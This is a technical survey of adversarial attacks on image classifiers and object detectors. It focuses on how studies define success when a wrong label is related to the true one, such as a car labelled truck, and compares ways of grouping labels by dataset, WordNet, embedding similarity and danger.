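# Adversarial attacks that push a classifier away from related labels

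## Classifiers, detectors and what counts as a successful attack

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong output. Image-recognition models are the usual target, and most studies count any wrong label as a success, which can be misleading. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), Hoory, Shapira and colleagues attached screens to a parked car and displayed patterns that kept an object detector from reporting a car. In some video frames, the detector still found the vehicle but labeled it a bus or truck. Those frames counted as successes because the label "car" was gone.

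Hoory and colleagues noted that mistaking a car for a truck may have little effect on an autonomous car. A driving system that brakes for cars presumably brakes for trucks too, but they did not test this on a driving system, so the point is an assumption. It led them to the stricter goal covered here, an attack that suppresses a whole set of related labels (car, bus and truck in their case) so that the object receives an unrelated label or goes unreported.

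### From scores to a label

A classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The labels on the list are fine labels, meaning specific classes such as car, bus or truck and not a broad kind such as vehicle. For each label $i$ the network computes a raw score, the logit $z_i$. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

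The probabilities are positive and add up to one. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability, which is also the label with the highest logit.

Training requires a measure of how wrong the model is on a given image. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the true label $y$. The loss is zero when $p_y = 1$ and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. It depends only on $p_y$, so the way the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong labels does not affect it.

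### How an attack finds its change

An adversarial example is an altered image that the model gets wrong although a person still sees the original object. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes two basic goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any output other than the true label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. In both cases a limit, usually written $\epsilon$, keeps the altered image close to the original.

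The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the loss. The sign function keeps this direction but discards the gradient's size, so each pixel moves by the same small step $\alpha$. $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has moved past the limit to the nearest allowed value. In a targeted attack,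 the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen wrong label and moves the pixels in the opposite direction to lower the loss.

The changes are typically small. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, attacked object detectors with a limit of 0.031, a step of 0.008 and ten steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is about 8 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Four steps in one direction already exceed it, so projection is needed to bring the change back within the limit.

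Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, even though the altered images were far apart. A few runs therefore give a fair idea of how high the loss can go. They don't give the same assurance about which wrong label the classifier will output, because cross-entropy does not distinguish between wrong labels.

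PGD needs the model's gradient, which can't be computed without the weights. An attacker who has the weights works in the white-box setting, which Hoory and colleagues assume throughout. In the black-box setting, the attacker either sees only the model's scores or final label, or builds the attack on a substitute model and relies on it also working against the target.

Attacks also differ in where they make the change. A digital attack edits the pixels of an image file. A physical attack alters the scene before the camera records it, often with a patch, which is a printed or displayed pattern that covers part of the object. A patch can use any colours, so the limit is on its size and position rather than on how much each pixel changes. However, the pattern has to work despite camera noise, changing light and different viewing angles. To prepare for this, Hoory and colleagues randomly varied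 the brightness and contrast of their patches, and added noise, at every training step. *VIPA* (2026) describes a physical attack on classifiers that uses a projector instead of a patch. It optimises the pattern using the combined simulated losses from several viewpoints, then projects it onto the object.

### What a detector adds

A classifier gives one answer for the whole image, while an object detector also has to determine how many objects there are and where. Earlier detectors ran a classifier on many regions of the image. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, a one-stage detector, which is a single network that predicts all boxes and labels in one pass.

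The version in the car study is YOLOv2, from Redmon and Farhadi (2016), in *YOLO9000*. It divides the image into a grid, 13 by 13 cells for an input of 416 by 416 pixels, and predicts five boxes in each cell, 845 in all. Every box comes with

- four numbers for its position and size,
- an objectness score, for whether the box contains any object at all, and
- a probability for each label, on the condition that there is an object.

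Most of the 845 boxes contain nothing of interest, and several often surround the same object, so the detector filters them in two steps. It first drops every box whose score is below a detection threshold. Hoory and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 and describe it as a cut on objectness. Chow and colleagues, writing about YOLOv3, apply the threshold to the product of objectness and the highest label probability. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the box with the best score and removes others that overlap it heavily.

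Newer detectors can skip the second step, NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) explains that YOLOv10 trains an extra branch to produce a single matched prediction for each object. A separate paper, *YOLO26* (2026), lists the 2026 model as NMS-free too in its comparison of versions. With or without NMS, a final box can have the wrong label.

This structure gives an attacker two ways to make a car disappear from the output. Suppose a box has an objectness of 0.9 and a car probability of 0.8. The product is 0.72, above a threshold of 0.5, so the detector reports a car. If the attack leaves objectness alone and moves the 0.8 from car to cake, the detector reports a cake. If the attack lowers objectness to 0.3, the product falls to 0.24, and the detector drops the box and misses the object. This can't happen with an ordinary classifier, because it always outputs the label with the highest softmax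 probability.

An attack can also make a detector miss an object by lowering the label probabilities instead of objectness. If objectness stays at 0.9 but no label probability exceeds 0.3, their product is at most 0.27. A detector that applies a higher threshold to the product reports nothing, while one that checks only objectness keeps the box and assigns the most probable label. The same image can therefore produce a miss in one system and a wrong label in another.

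Chow and colleagues deliberately produced both outcomes with digital attacks. One attack aimed to make the detector report no objects. It cut the mean average precision (mAP) of a YOLOv3 detector on the PASCAL VOC test images from 83.43% to 0.31%. mAP is the usual accuracy measure for detectors. It combines how many of the objects the detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct, label by label. Another attack kept the boxes but changed the labels, so that the detector labelled a stop sign as an umbrella.

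### Counting successes

Ordinary success means that the model's output is no longer the true fine label. The attack success rate is the share of images on which this happens. For a detector and a car, Hoory and colleagues write it as

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{frames with no car in the output}}{\text{all frames}} \times 100$$

An invented example with five labels shows what this leaves out. The image is of a car, and the clean logits are 5 for car, 4 for truck, 3 for bus, 0 for person and −1 for cake. One attack changes them to 3, 5, 2, 0 and −1. Another changes them to 3, −1, 2, 0 and 5.

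| Label | Clean image | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 66.1% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| truck | 24.3% | 83.7% | 0.2% |
| bus | 8.9% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| person | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| cake | 0.2% | 0.2% | 83.7% |
| Output | car | truck | cake |
| Ordinary success | – | yes | yes |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.41 | 2.18 | 2.18 |

An attack that makes the classifier label all of a hundred frames "truck" has a success rate of 100%, and so does one that makes it label them all "cake". The loss is also the same for both, so an attacker who monitors it during the search can't tell which result is coming. A stricter measure, group-level success, would require an output other than car, bus or truck, so the "truck" attack would fail.

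Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare because their denominators differ. The formula above divides by all frames, so it counts a frame as a success for the attack even if the detector would have missed the car anyway. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, report a targeted success rate of 35.4% over only the images that the model had classified correctly before the attack, which excludes errors the attack did not cause.

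Many detector studies report the drop in mAP instead of a success rate, but mAP also fails to distinguish related from unrelated wrong labels. A car labelled truck counts as a missed car plus a false truck, just as a car labelled cake counts as a missed car plus a false cake. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) drew the wrong labels at random for each image, and either bus or dog would do for a car. They cut the mAP of one version of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, from 72.07% to 3.36%, but that drop does not show how many of the wrong labels were related to the correct ones.

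Chow and colleagues came closer to a direct check by running their mislabelling attack twice, once towards the label that the detector ranked second for each object and once towards the label it ranked last. On PASCAL VOC, the mAP of the same YOLOv3 detector fell to 4.58% with the second-ranked labels and to 1.73% with the last-ranked ones. For a car, the second-ranked label could well be truck, while the last-ranked label could be almost anything, but a reader who has only the mAP figures would conclude that the two attacks do nearly equal damage. Rank is not the same as relatedness, however, and the study did not sort its results by meaning.

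### Two uses of the word "semantic"

Hoory and colleagues use the term "semantic adversarial patch" for a patch that suppresses all the related labels. "Semantic" here refers to the meanings of the output labels, where "truck" is closer to "car" than "cake" is. Much of the literature instead uses "semantic" for attacks that change meaningful features of the input, such as colour, but leave the object recognisable.

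Hosseini and Poovendran, in an early example, require an attack to change the model's output while a person still sees the same object, but they set no limit on how much the image can change. Their method shifts hue and saturation uniformly across the image, trying up to 1,000 random shifts. It reduced the accuracy of VGG16, an image classifier, from 93.6% to 5.7% on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes that include automobile and truck. A colour shift that made the model label an automobile as a truck would count as a semantic attack under their definition, but it is the kind of result that a semantic patch should avoid.

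Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, used a generative model to edit single attributes of a face, for instance by adding eyeglasses, until a gender classifier changed its answer. Most of their experiments involve only two labels, so there is only one possible wrong answer and no distinction between related and unrelated ones. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) takes a similar approach but varies the pose. Classifiers failed on familiar objects, such as school buses and fire trucks, when these were shown at unusual angles. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, generated sets of images that keep the object's identity and vary its pose, viewpoint or background.

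All of these attacks restrict how the image may change, but their definitions don't restrict which wrong label results. An attack can still produce an unrelated label by accident. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), a change of colours led a classifier to label a car as a tench, a freshwater fish, possibly because the blue tint resembled water. The word "semantic" in that title describes the recolouring, and would still apply if the classifier had chosen a related label such as "truck".

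## When two labels count as related

An attack that has to avoid related labels needs an exact list of them. For an image of a car, "tench" is clearly unrelated, but it is less clear whether "boat" or "bicycle" is related. Papers on these attacks largely agree on what success means once the list exists. However, they choose the list in very different ways, so the same wrong label can count as a success in one study and a failure in another.

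### Group-level success

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022), in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, start from a classifier $f$ with a fixed list of fine labels. A map $S$ gives each label $y$ its group $S(y)$, which they call a superclass. In the car example $S(\text{car})$ is {car, bus, truck}, and this is the related set $C$. An altered image $x^*$ is a superclass adversarial example of an image $x$ with true label $y$ if

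$$f(x^*) \notin S(y) \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, x^*) \le \epsilon$$

The first part is group-level success, which means the output is not any of the labels in the related set. The second part is the usual limit on the size of the change, measured by the distance $d$.

A label always belongs to its own group, so every group-level success is also an ordinary success. The reverse isn't always true when the group has more than one label, because the classifier may choose another label in the same group. When $S(y) = \{y\}$, the two definitions coincide. For example, "person" is alone in its group in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs that many detectors train on, so any wrong label for a pedestrian is a group-level success.

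A larger set of related labels makes success harder. If the outputs stay the same, adding "motorcycle" to the set can only lower the success rate or leave it unchanged. If the set contained every label, no attack could succeed. A group-level success rate therefore means little unless the study also lists the labels in the set.

Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, had earlier set four conditions for what they call a hierarchical adversarial example:

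- the classifier gives the original image its true fine label;
- a person can't tell the altered image from the original;
- the classifier gives the altered image a wrong fine label;
- the wrong label lies outside the true label's group.

Without the last condition, this is the definition of an ordinary adversarial example. The definition by Kumano and colleagues doesn't require the classifier to label the original image correctly, and adding that requirement changes the count. The table shows four cases for an image of a car, where the related labels are car, bus and truck.

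| Output before the attack | Output after the attack | Ordinary success | Output outside $S(y)$ | All four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | truck | yes | no | no |
| car | cake | yes | yes | yes |
| truck | cake | yes | yes | no |
| cake | cake | yes | yes | no |

In the last row the attack has achieved nothing, but the image satisfies the looser definition. There can be many such images. Kumano and colleagues report group accuracy, the share of images whose predicted label lies in the correct group. Before any attack, it was 87.5% for an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 100 labels, and 81.7% for one on ImageNet, a larger benchmark with 1,000 labels. An attack that changed nothing would therefore score 12.5% and 18.3% under that definition. It would score 23.5% and 35.8% against classifiers trained to resist attacks, which are less accurate on clean images.

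The condition about what a person can see also needs adjusting, because nobody can check it at every step of a search. Ma and colleagues instead limit how much each image may change, but that limit doesn't suit a patch, which is plainly visible.

Both papers define success for classifiers. Their definitions extend naturally to detectors by counting a group-level success when the detector reports no label from the related set for the object, whether it reports an unrelated label such as "cake" or misses the object. This treats the two outcomes as equal, although their consequences may be very different.

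### Hand-picked sets and dataset groups

The simplest method is to name the related labels by hand, as Hoory and colleagues did with car, bus and truck. Ma and colleagues note that a user can also build a custom hierarchy around the mistakes that matter most in an application. A hand-picked set can fit its task closely, but it depends on what its author thought of. A driving system presumably brakes for motorcycles too, so there is a case for adding motorcycle to the three vehicle labels, and then bicycle and train.

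Many datasets come with their labels already grouped, so studies don't have to define their own groups. The groups vary widely in size, and the two ImageNet groupings in this table cover the same 1,000 labels.

| Grouping | Labels | Groups | Mean labels per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| COCO | 80 | 12 | 6.7 |
| Cityscapes | 30 | 8 | 3.8 |
| ImageNet, fine grouping | 1,000 | 558 | 1.8 |
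| ImageNet, coarse grouping | 1,000 | 11 | 90.9 |

Kumano and colleagues used the fine ImageNet grouping, which divides 1,000 labels into 558 groups. Putting at least two labels in every group would require 1,116 labels, so at least 116 groups must contain a single label. For those labels, the group-level test is the same as the ordinary test.

Groups of equal size can still have odd boundaries. CIFAR-100 splits vehicles into two groups: bus, pickup truck, train, motorcycle and bicycle in one, and streetcar, tractor, tank, rocket and lawn mower in the other. Under this scheme, an attack succeeds at the group level if it turns a bus into a streetcar but fails if it turns the bus into a bicycle. A reader who knows only that a study used "the CIFAR-100 groups" would probably not expect that.

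### Cutting the WordNet tree

WordNet is a database of English words that links each term to broader ones: a canoe is a kind of boat, and so on up to very general categories. It gives a way to group labels by meaning without judging every pair. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, used it for the coarse grouping in the table. Their attack trains a network to imitate an ordinary photo filter, such as one that sharpens detail, while pushing the classifier's output into a different group. The 11 groups are

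- dogs (130 labels)
- other mammals (88)
- birds (59)
- reptiles, fish and amphibians (60)
- invertebrates (61)
- food, plants and fungi (63)
- devices (172)
- structures and furnishing (90)
- clothes and covering (92)
- implements, containers and miscellaneous objects (117)
- vehicles (68)

One stated reason for grouping labels is that some ImageNet labels are near-synonyms, such as "screen" and "television". An attack that swaps those two barely changes the meaning of the label. The groups deal with this, but they are uneven. Dogs have their own group because ImageNet has so many dog labels, so changing the prediction from a dog to a cat counts as a success. Any two of the 172 device labels count as related, however little the devices have in common.

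These oddities come from where one cuts the tree. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, tried to find a suitable level for each label. They generate adversarial images from a written instruction instead of altering an existing photograph, which gives the attack a lot of freedom. They argue that this freedom makes an ordinary untargeted test too easy, and that if the instruction asks for a great white shark, the label "tiger shark" shouldn't count as a success.

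In their procedure, annotators first decide which WordNet categories are too broad to be useful and remove them. The lowest remaining category on each path up the tree then becomes a candidate, and any candidate that lies beneath another drops out. For a canoe, the resulting category is "boat", so the attack has to produce a label that does not have "boat" among its WordNet ancestors. This is the condition $f(x^*) \notin S(y)$ again, where $S(y)$ contains every label under the chosen category.

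### Similarity from language models

A tree can also supply a score. The Wu-Palmer measure compares the depth of two terms with the depth of their closest shared ancestor:

$$\text{WUP}(a,b) = \frac{2 \cdot \text{depth(shared ancestor)}}{\text{depth}(a) + \text{depth}(b)}$$

As an invented example, suppose car and truck sit at depth 11 and their closest shared ancestor is at depth 10. Their score is 20/22, or 0.91. If cake sits at depth 8 and its closest shared ancestor with car is a general one at depth 3, cake and car score 6/19, or 0.32. Every other label at depth 8 with the same closest shared ancestor with car also scores 0.32, so the measure can't rank them.

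Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, see these ties and the manual work of matching each label to an entry as weaknesses of WordNet. They instead feed each label's name, such as "school bus", to a pretrained model that turns text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They measure how similar two labels are by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. They tried the language models BERT and TinyLlama, as well as CLIP, a model trained on images together with text.

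To choose targets for targeted attacks, they picked the most similar and the least similar label to each true label, according to each source. They then ran five attacks on three ImageNet classifiers and measured how often the attacks reached their targets. They also measured severity on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning the classifier's output was further from the true label.

| Source of similarity | Target reached, most similar label | Target reached, least similar label | Severity, most similar label | Severity, least similar label |
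|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 55.6% | 43.8% | 0.120 | 0.292 |
| CLIP | 55.3% | 39.2% | 0.125 | 0.312 |
| BERT | 47.7% | 40.7% | 0.188 | 0.297 |
| TinyLlama | 45.9% | 39.9% | 0.216 | 0.303 |

Attacks reached the similar label more often than the dissimilar one with all four sources, so label names alone partly predict how image classifiers arrange their labels. WordNet and CLIP were better than the other two sources at finding similar labels. The dissimilar labels chosen with the three pretrained models were somewhat harder to reach than those chosen with WordNet. CLIP had the widest gap in attack success between its similar and dissimilar labels, perhaps because it was trained on images and its embeddings therefore contain some information about appearance.

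The ranking of the sources is less secure. Each average covers only 15 combinations of attack and classifier, and the results varied enormously among them. PGD reached almost every target, similar or dissimilar. The gap between the two kinds of target came largely from weaker attacks. With WordNet's targets, one weaker attack on one classifier reached the similar label on 30% of images and the dissimilar label on 4%. A four-point difference between two sources' averages is therefore weak evidence that one captures relatedness better. The experiment also tests how easily an attack can reach a label, not whether the mistake would matter.

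Filus and Cruz-Duarte use the scores to choose one target at a time. To get a related set from them, an attacker would have to add a cut-off $\tau$ and include every label that scores at least that much:

$$S_\tau(y) = \{\, i : \text{similarity}(y, i) \ge \tau \,\}$$

Sets like this can overlap. For example, car and tractor may each be close enough to truck to meet the cut-off, but not close enough to each other. Kumano and colleagues assume that groups never overlap, whereas Ma and colleagues allow it. Group-level success is still well defined when sets overlap, because it depends only on whether the output lies in the true label's own set. Group accuracy should also be defined using the true label's set, since a predicted label may belong to more than one group.

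### Degrees instead of a yes or no

A group treats all its members as equally related and everything else as equally unrelated. A graded measure replaces this with a severity $r(y, y')$ for each pair of true label $y$ and output $y'$, and averages it over the $N$ attacked images:

$$\text{mean severity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r\left(y_i, f(x_i^*)\right)$$

Ordinary success is the special case where $r$ is 0 for the true label and 1 for every other label. For group-level success, $r$ is 0 for every label in the related set and 1 for every other label.

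The severity scores in the table above use a graded measure of this type, the Dissimilarity Metric. It ranks all labels by their closeness to the true one and divides the rank of the predicted label by the number of labels. On ImageNet, the nearest wrong label scores about 0.001, and one halfway down the ranking scores about 0.5. The ranking comes from the weights of the classifier under attack, so the same mistake can score differently on two classifiers. Filus and Cruz-Duarte themselves reject using a classifier's own weights to choose targets, because the weights differ from model to model. The same objection applies to using the weights to score the results.

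A different approach puts the grading into the limit on the change. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, want to separate changes that leave the true content of an image intact, such as blur, from changes that turn it into a picture of something else. They call a direction unsafe if it leads from the image $x$, with label $y$, towards a training image $\tilde{x}$ with a different label $c$. The threat of a change $\delta$ is how far it moves along such a direction $u$, relative to the distance to $\tilde{x}$. Their WordNet-weighted version is

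$$d_{\text{PD-W}}(x, \delta) = \max_{u} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle, 0)}{\beta \, W(y,c) \, \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2}$$

The term $\langle \delta, u \rangle$ is the part of the change that points along $u$. The constant $\beta$ is one half, and $W(y,c)$ is the WordNet distance between the two labels, scaled between 0 and 1.

Suppose a change moves a picture of a car a quarter of the way towards a picture of a truck, and $W$ is 0.25. The threat is 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.25), or 2. A change that moves it a quarter of the way towards a cake, with $W$ equal to 1, has a threat of 0.5. Threat here means the risk that the picture's true label changes, and the formula makes it higher for the more closely related label. If the limit is 1, the test rules out the move towards the truck but permits the one towards the cake. The requirement on the classifier is therefore weaker between car and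 truck than between car and cake, which is similar to the idea of a related set.

The weighting made almost no difference in practice. Muthukumar and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers built to resist attacks, and accuracy under attack differed by at most 0.01 between the weighted and unweighted versions. They take this as a sign that the classifiers fail to tell even distant labels apart. An imperfect attack may be part of the explanation. Three of the six classifiers scored slightly lower under the weighted version, which a perfect attack could not cause because that version permits fewer changes. The test used a standard attack and then shrank its changes to fit the limit, and Muthukumar and colleagues note that an attack designed for the new limit would give a more accurate result.

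Hu and colleagues adjust the success rate in another way. A generated image might fool a classifier simply because it is a poor picture of a shark. For each adversarial image their system therefore also generates a similar, harmless one, and the relative success rate counts only the pairs in which the classifier recognises the harmless image:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{relative}} = \frac{\text{pairs with a successful attack and a correct harmless image}}{\text{pairs with a correct harmless image}}$$

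If the classifier recognises 80 of 100 harmless images and the attack succeeds on 40 of those 80, the success rate is 50%. Leaving out the other 20 images serves the same purpose as the requirement by Ma and colleagues that the classifier get the original image right. The attack still either succeeds or fails on each image, so the measure isn't fully graded.

Success rates can change a lot with the level of the labels. In one setup, the method by Hu and colleagues scored 62.0% against the fine ImageNet labels and 47.9% against the broader categories, while an older attack, MI-FGSM, dropped from 41.5% to 22.8%. In another setup, MI-FGSM rose from 58.8% to 63.7%. This rise is consistent with the rule that a larger set can't raise the success rate, because the two tests used different instructions and therefore different images. The figures therefore mix the effects of the stricter test and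 the new images. Scoring the same outputs under both sets of labels would separate these effects.

### Looks, meaning and danger

Kumano and colleagues describe the CIFAR-100 groups as based on visual similarity, while Ma and colleagues describe them as based on semantic similarity. The two are easy to confuse because things of the same kind often look alike. Cars and trucks, for example, both have wheels and windows. When two labels are similar in meaning but not in appearance, or the reverse, whether an attack counts as a success depends on which kind of similarity is used.

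COCO puts boat in its vehicle group, along with airplane, train and bicycle. CIFAR-10 groups ship and airplane with automobile and truck. These groups make sense by meaning, because everything in them carries people or goods, but they make less sense for a camera on a motorway. An attack that makes a detector report a car as an airplane would fail the group-level test because both labels are vehicles, even though driving systems aren't designed to expect airplanes on the road.

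Speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 look nearly identical and belong to the same category, but they give a driver very different instructions. A school bus and a truck are similar in size and shape, but in some places traffic has to stop for a school bus that is letting children off. If labels were grouped by appearance or by WordNet, either pair would probably count as related, and confusing the two labels would count as a harmless mistake.

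Dataset groups often put together labels that are dangerous to confuse. In COCO, "stop sign" shares a group with "bench" and "parking meter". Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with a label for every pixel, groups road and sidewalk under "flat" and traffic light and pole under "object". Mistaking a sidewalk for a road therefore stays within the group, though it would be a very serious mistake for a self-driving car. A driver would brake for either a dog or a cat, but the 11-group ImageNet scheme puts them in different groups.

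This is awkward for the argument behind group-level attacks, which is about danger. Kumano and colleagues open with a driving system that mistakes a cat for a sign setting a minimum speed of 120 km/h, and Ma and colleagues with one that mistakes a pedestrian for a car. But their experiments use general-purpose groups that were not designed for driving. Kumano and colleagues recognise this gap. Their definition works with any grouping, and they propose one based on danger as future work.

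Labels can be grouped by consequence when the application is narrow. Shamsabadi and colleagues describe a scheme that divides 365 scene types into 60 private and 305 non-private ones. An earlier attack, P-FGSM, uses these two groups and draws its target from the non-private labels. A bedroom and a bathroom can belong to the same group without looking alike, because the grouping depends only on whether the label reveals something private.

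Related labels are harder to define for driving, because the danger of a mistake depends on which label is the true one. Mistaking a pedestrian for a plastic bag may lead to a collision, while the reverse mistake leads to unnecessary braking. Groups can't express this difference, because two labels are either in the same group or not. A severity $r(y, y')$ can, because it may differ from $r(y', y)$, but somebody has to set a value for each ordered pair, which means 80 × 79 = 6,320 values for COCO's 80 labels.

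| Way of drawing the set | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | The mistakes its author considers harmless in one application | Related labels the author didn't think of |
| Dataset groups | A shared standard that other studies can reuse | The application, as with stop sign and bench |
| WordNet | Kinds of things, at whatever level one cuts the tree | Appearance and use |
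| Language-model or CLIP similarity | Degrees of closeness for any label with a name | The reason two labels are close, and where to put the cut-off |
| Danger | The consequence of the mistake | A standard that carries over to other applications |

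## Why ordinary attacks tend to land on a related label

An ordinary untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, yet the patches of Hoory and colleagues sometimes got a car labelled as a bus or truck. This happens largely because the attack tends to end at the wrong label that takes the smallest change to reach. For a picture of a car, that is more often "truck" than "cake".

### The nearest boundary

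A decision boundary is the set of images at which two labels tie for the highest logit. A linear classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values $x$ plus a constant, $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $w_i$ holds the weights for label $i$ and $b_i$ is the constant. The distance from an image to each boundary then has a simple formula.

Suppose an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to an image of a car. Label $j$ draws level with car, or overtakes it, when

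$$(w_j - w_{\text{car}}) \cdot \delta \;\ge\; z_{\text{car}} - z_j$$

The right side is the logit gap on the clean image, and the left side is how much of that gap the change closes. A change of a given length closes the most when it points exactly along $w_j - w_{\text{car}}$, and it then closes its own length times the norm (the length) of that difference. The smallest change that turns car into label $j$ is therefore

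$$d_j = \frac{z_{\text{car}} - z_j}{\lVert w_{\text{car}} - w_j \rVert_2}$$

The nearest label is the one with the smallest $d_j$. When the image reaches that label's boundary, it has not moved far enough to reach any other, so no third label can score higher than car. One more tiny step makes the classifier output the nearest label. Under the per-pixel limit that PGD uses, the formula is the same except that the sum of the absolute weight differences replaces the norm.

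The table applies the formula to the clean car image from the earlier example. The norms come from two invented classifiers that give the image the same scores.

| Label | Logit gap to car | Norm, classifier A | Distance, classifier A | Norm, classifier B | Distance, classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| bus | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.0 |
| person | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 4 | 1.25 |
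| cake | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

The smallest attack produces "truck" on classifier A but "person" on classifier B, although truck is still B's runner-up on the clean image. Classifier B uses nearly the same weights for car and truck, so almost any change that raises the truck score also raises the car score, and the small gap between the two scores is hard to close.

Related labels pull the formula in both directions, then. They share features such as wheels and windows, which makes the gap small, but it also makes the norm small. If the constants $b_i$ are zero, the norm cancels and the distance becomes

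$$d_j = \lVert x \rVert_2 \cos\theta_j$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the image and the weight difference $w_{\text{car}} - w_j$. What counts is how strongly the picture displays the features that separate the two labels. Most pictures of cars contain a great deal that separates a car from a cake and rather less that separates it from a truck. This is a tendency and not a theorem. In a picture of a low sports car with a pedestrian beside it, "person" could easily be nearer than "truck".

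Over a small distance, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model, with the gradient of each logit acting as its weights. DeepFool, an attack from 2016, uses this approximation to treat the boundaries around the image as flat. It moves the image toward the nearest one and repeats the calculation until the label changes. A targeted attack has less choice of boundary because it must reach a specific label. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that targeted examples usually lie farther from the original image, sometimes with the regions of other labels in between.

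### The direction PGD takes

PGD doesn't look for the nearest boundary. It climbs the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the true label. The gradient of that loss, however, does depend on how the classifier divides the rest. For a linear classifier and an image with true label $y$ it is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j \,(w_j - w_y)$$

An ordinary attack pushes the image towards every wrong label, weighting each by its current probability. On the clean car image, truck gets about 72% of the total weight, bus 26% and cake half a percent. As the probability of truck rises, its share of the weight rises too, so the attack tends to end on the wrong label that was most probable at the start.

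PGD also takes all its steps, even after the label has changed. In a network with curved boundaries, the later steps can carry the image through the nearest region and into another. The drift to related labels should therefore be stronger in attacks that stop at the first boundary than in attacks that use the full perturbation allowed.

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) found this pattern in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*. They ran seven attacks on four ImageNet classifiers of the time, using 10,000 images that the classifiers had labelled correctly, and recorded how far each attack pushed the original label down the ranking. DeepFool almost always just swapped the top two labels, and it never pushed the original label below third place. DeepFool scored 0.02 on every classifier on a summary measure of how far the label fell, while PGD scored between 0.68 and 0.83.

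Mopuri and colleagues also counted how often each attack caused a serious error, meaning that the new label's Wu-Palmer similarity to the old one was below 0.7. DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which both keep their changes to the image small, caused the fewest serious errors. PGD caused clearly more. Raising the learning rate of the Carlini and Wagner attack increased both the serious errors and the visible distortion of the image. An attacker who wants an inconspicuous change is therefore more likely to get a related label.

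### How many errors stay in the group

Several years earlier, in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio complained that ordinary attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. This led them to an attack that targets the least likely label instead. They gave the sled dogs as an example and did not count how often such mistakes happen. They thought the problem was small on CIFAR-10 because its ten classes are so distinct.

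Ma and colleagues measured the drift and found it on CIFAR-10 too. They attacked ordinary classifiers with 20 steps of PGD and a limit of 8/255. Among the images that ended up with a wrong fine label, 80.0% on CIFAR-10 and 36.8% on CIFAR-100 still had a label in the right group. They compare these shares with the 50% and 5% expected from picking a group at random. A slightly fairer baseline is to pick a wrong label at random, since the true label is already excluded, which gives 46.7% and 4.0%.

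| Dataset | Labels and groups | Random wrong label | Errors without an attack | Errors under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 in 2 | 46.7% | 84.5% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 25-label subset | 25 in 5 | 16.7% | 73.1% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 in 20 | 4.0% | 33.7% | 36.8% or 24.9% |

The last two columns show the percentage of errors in which the wrong label was still in the right group. The percentages for the 25-label subset are calculated from the accuracies that Ma and colleagues report for it.

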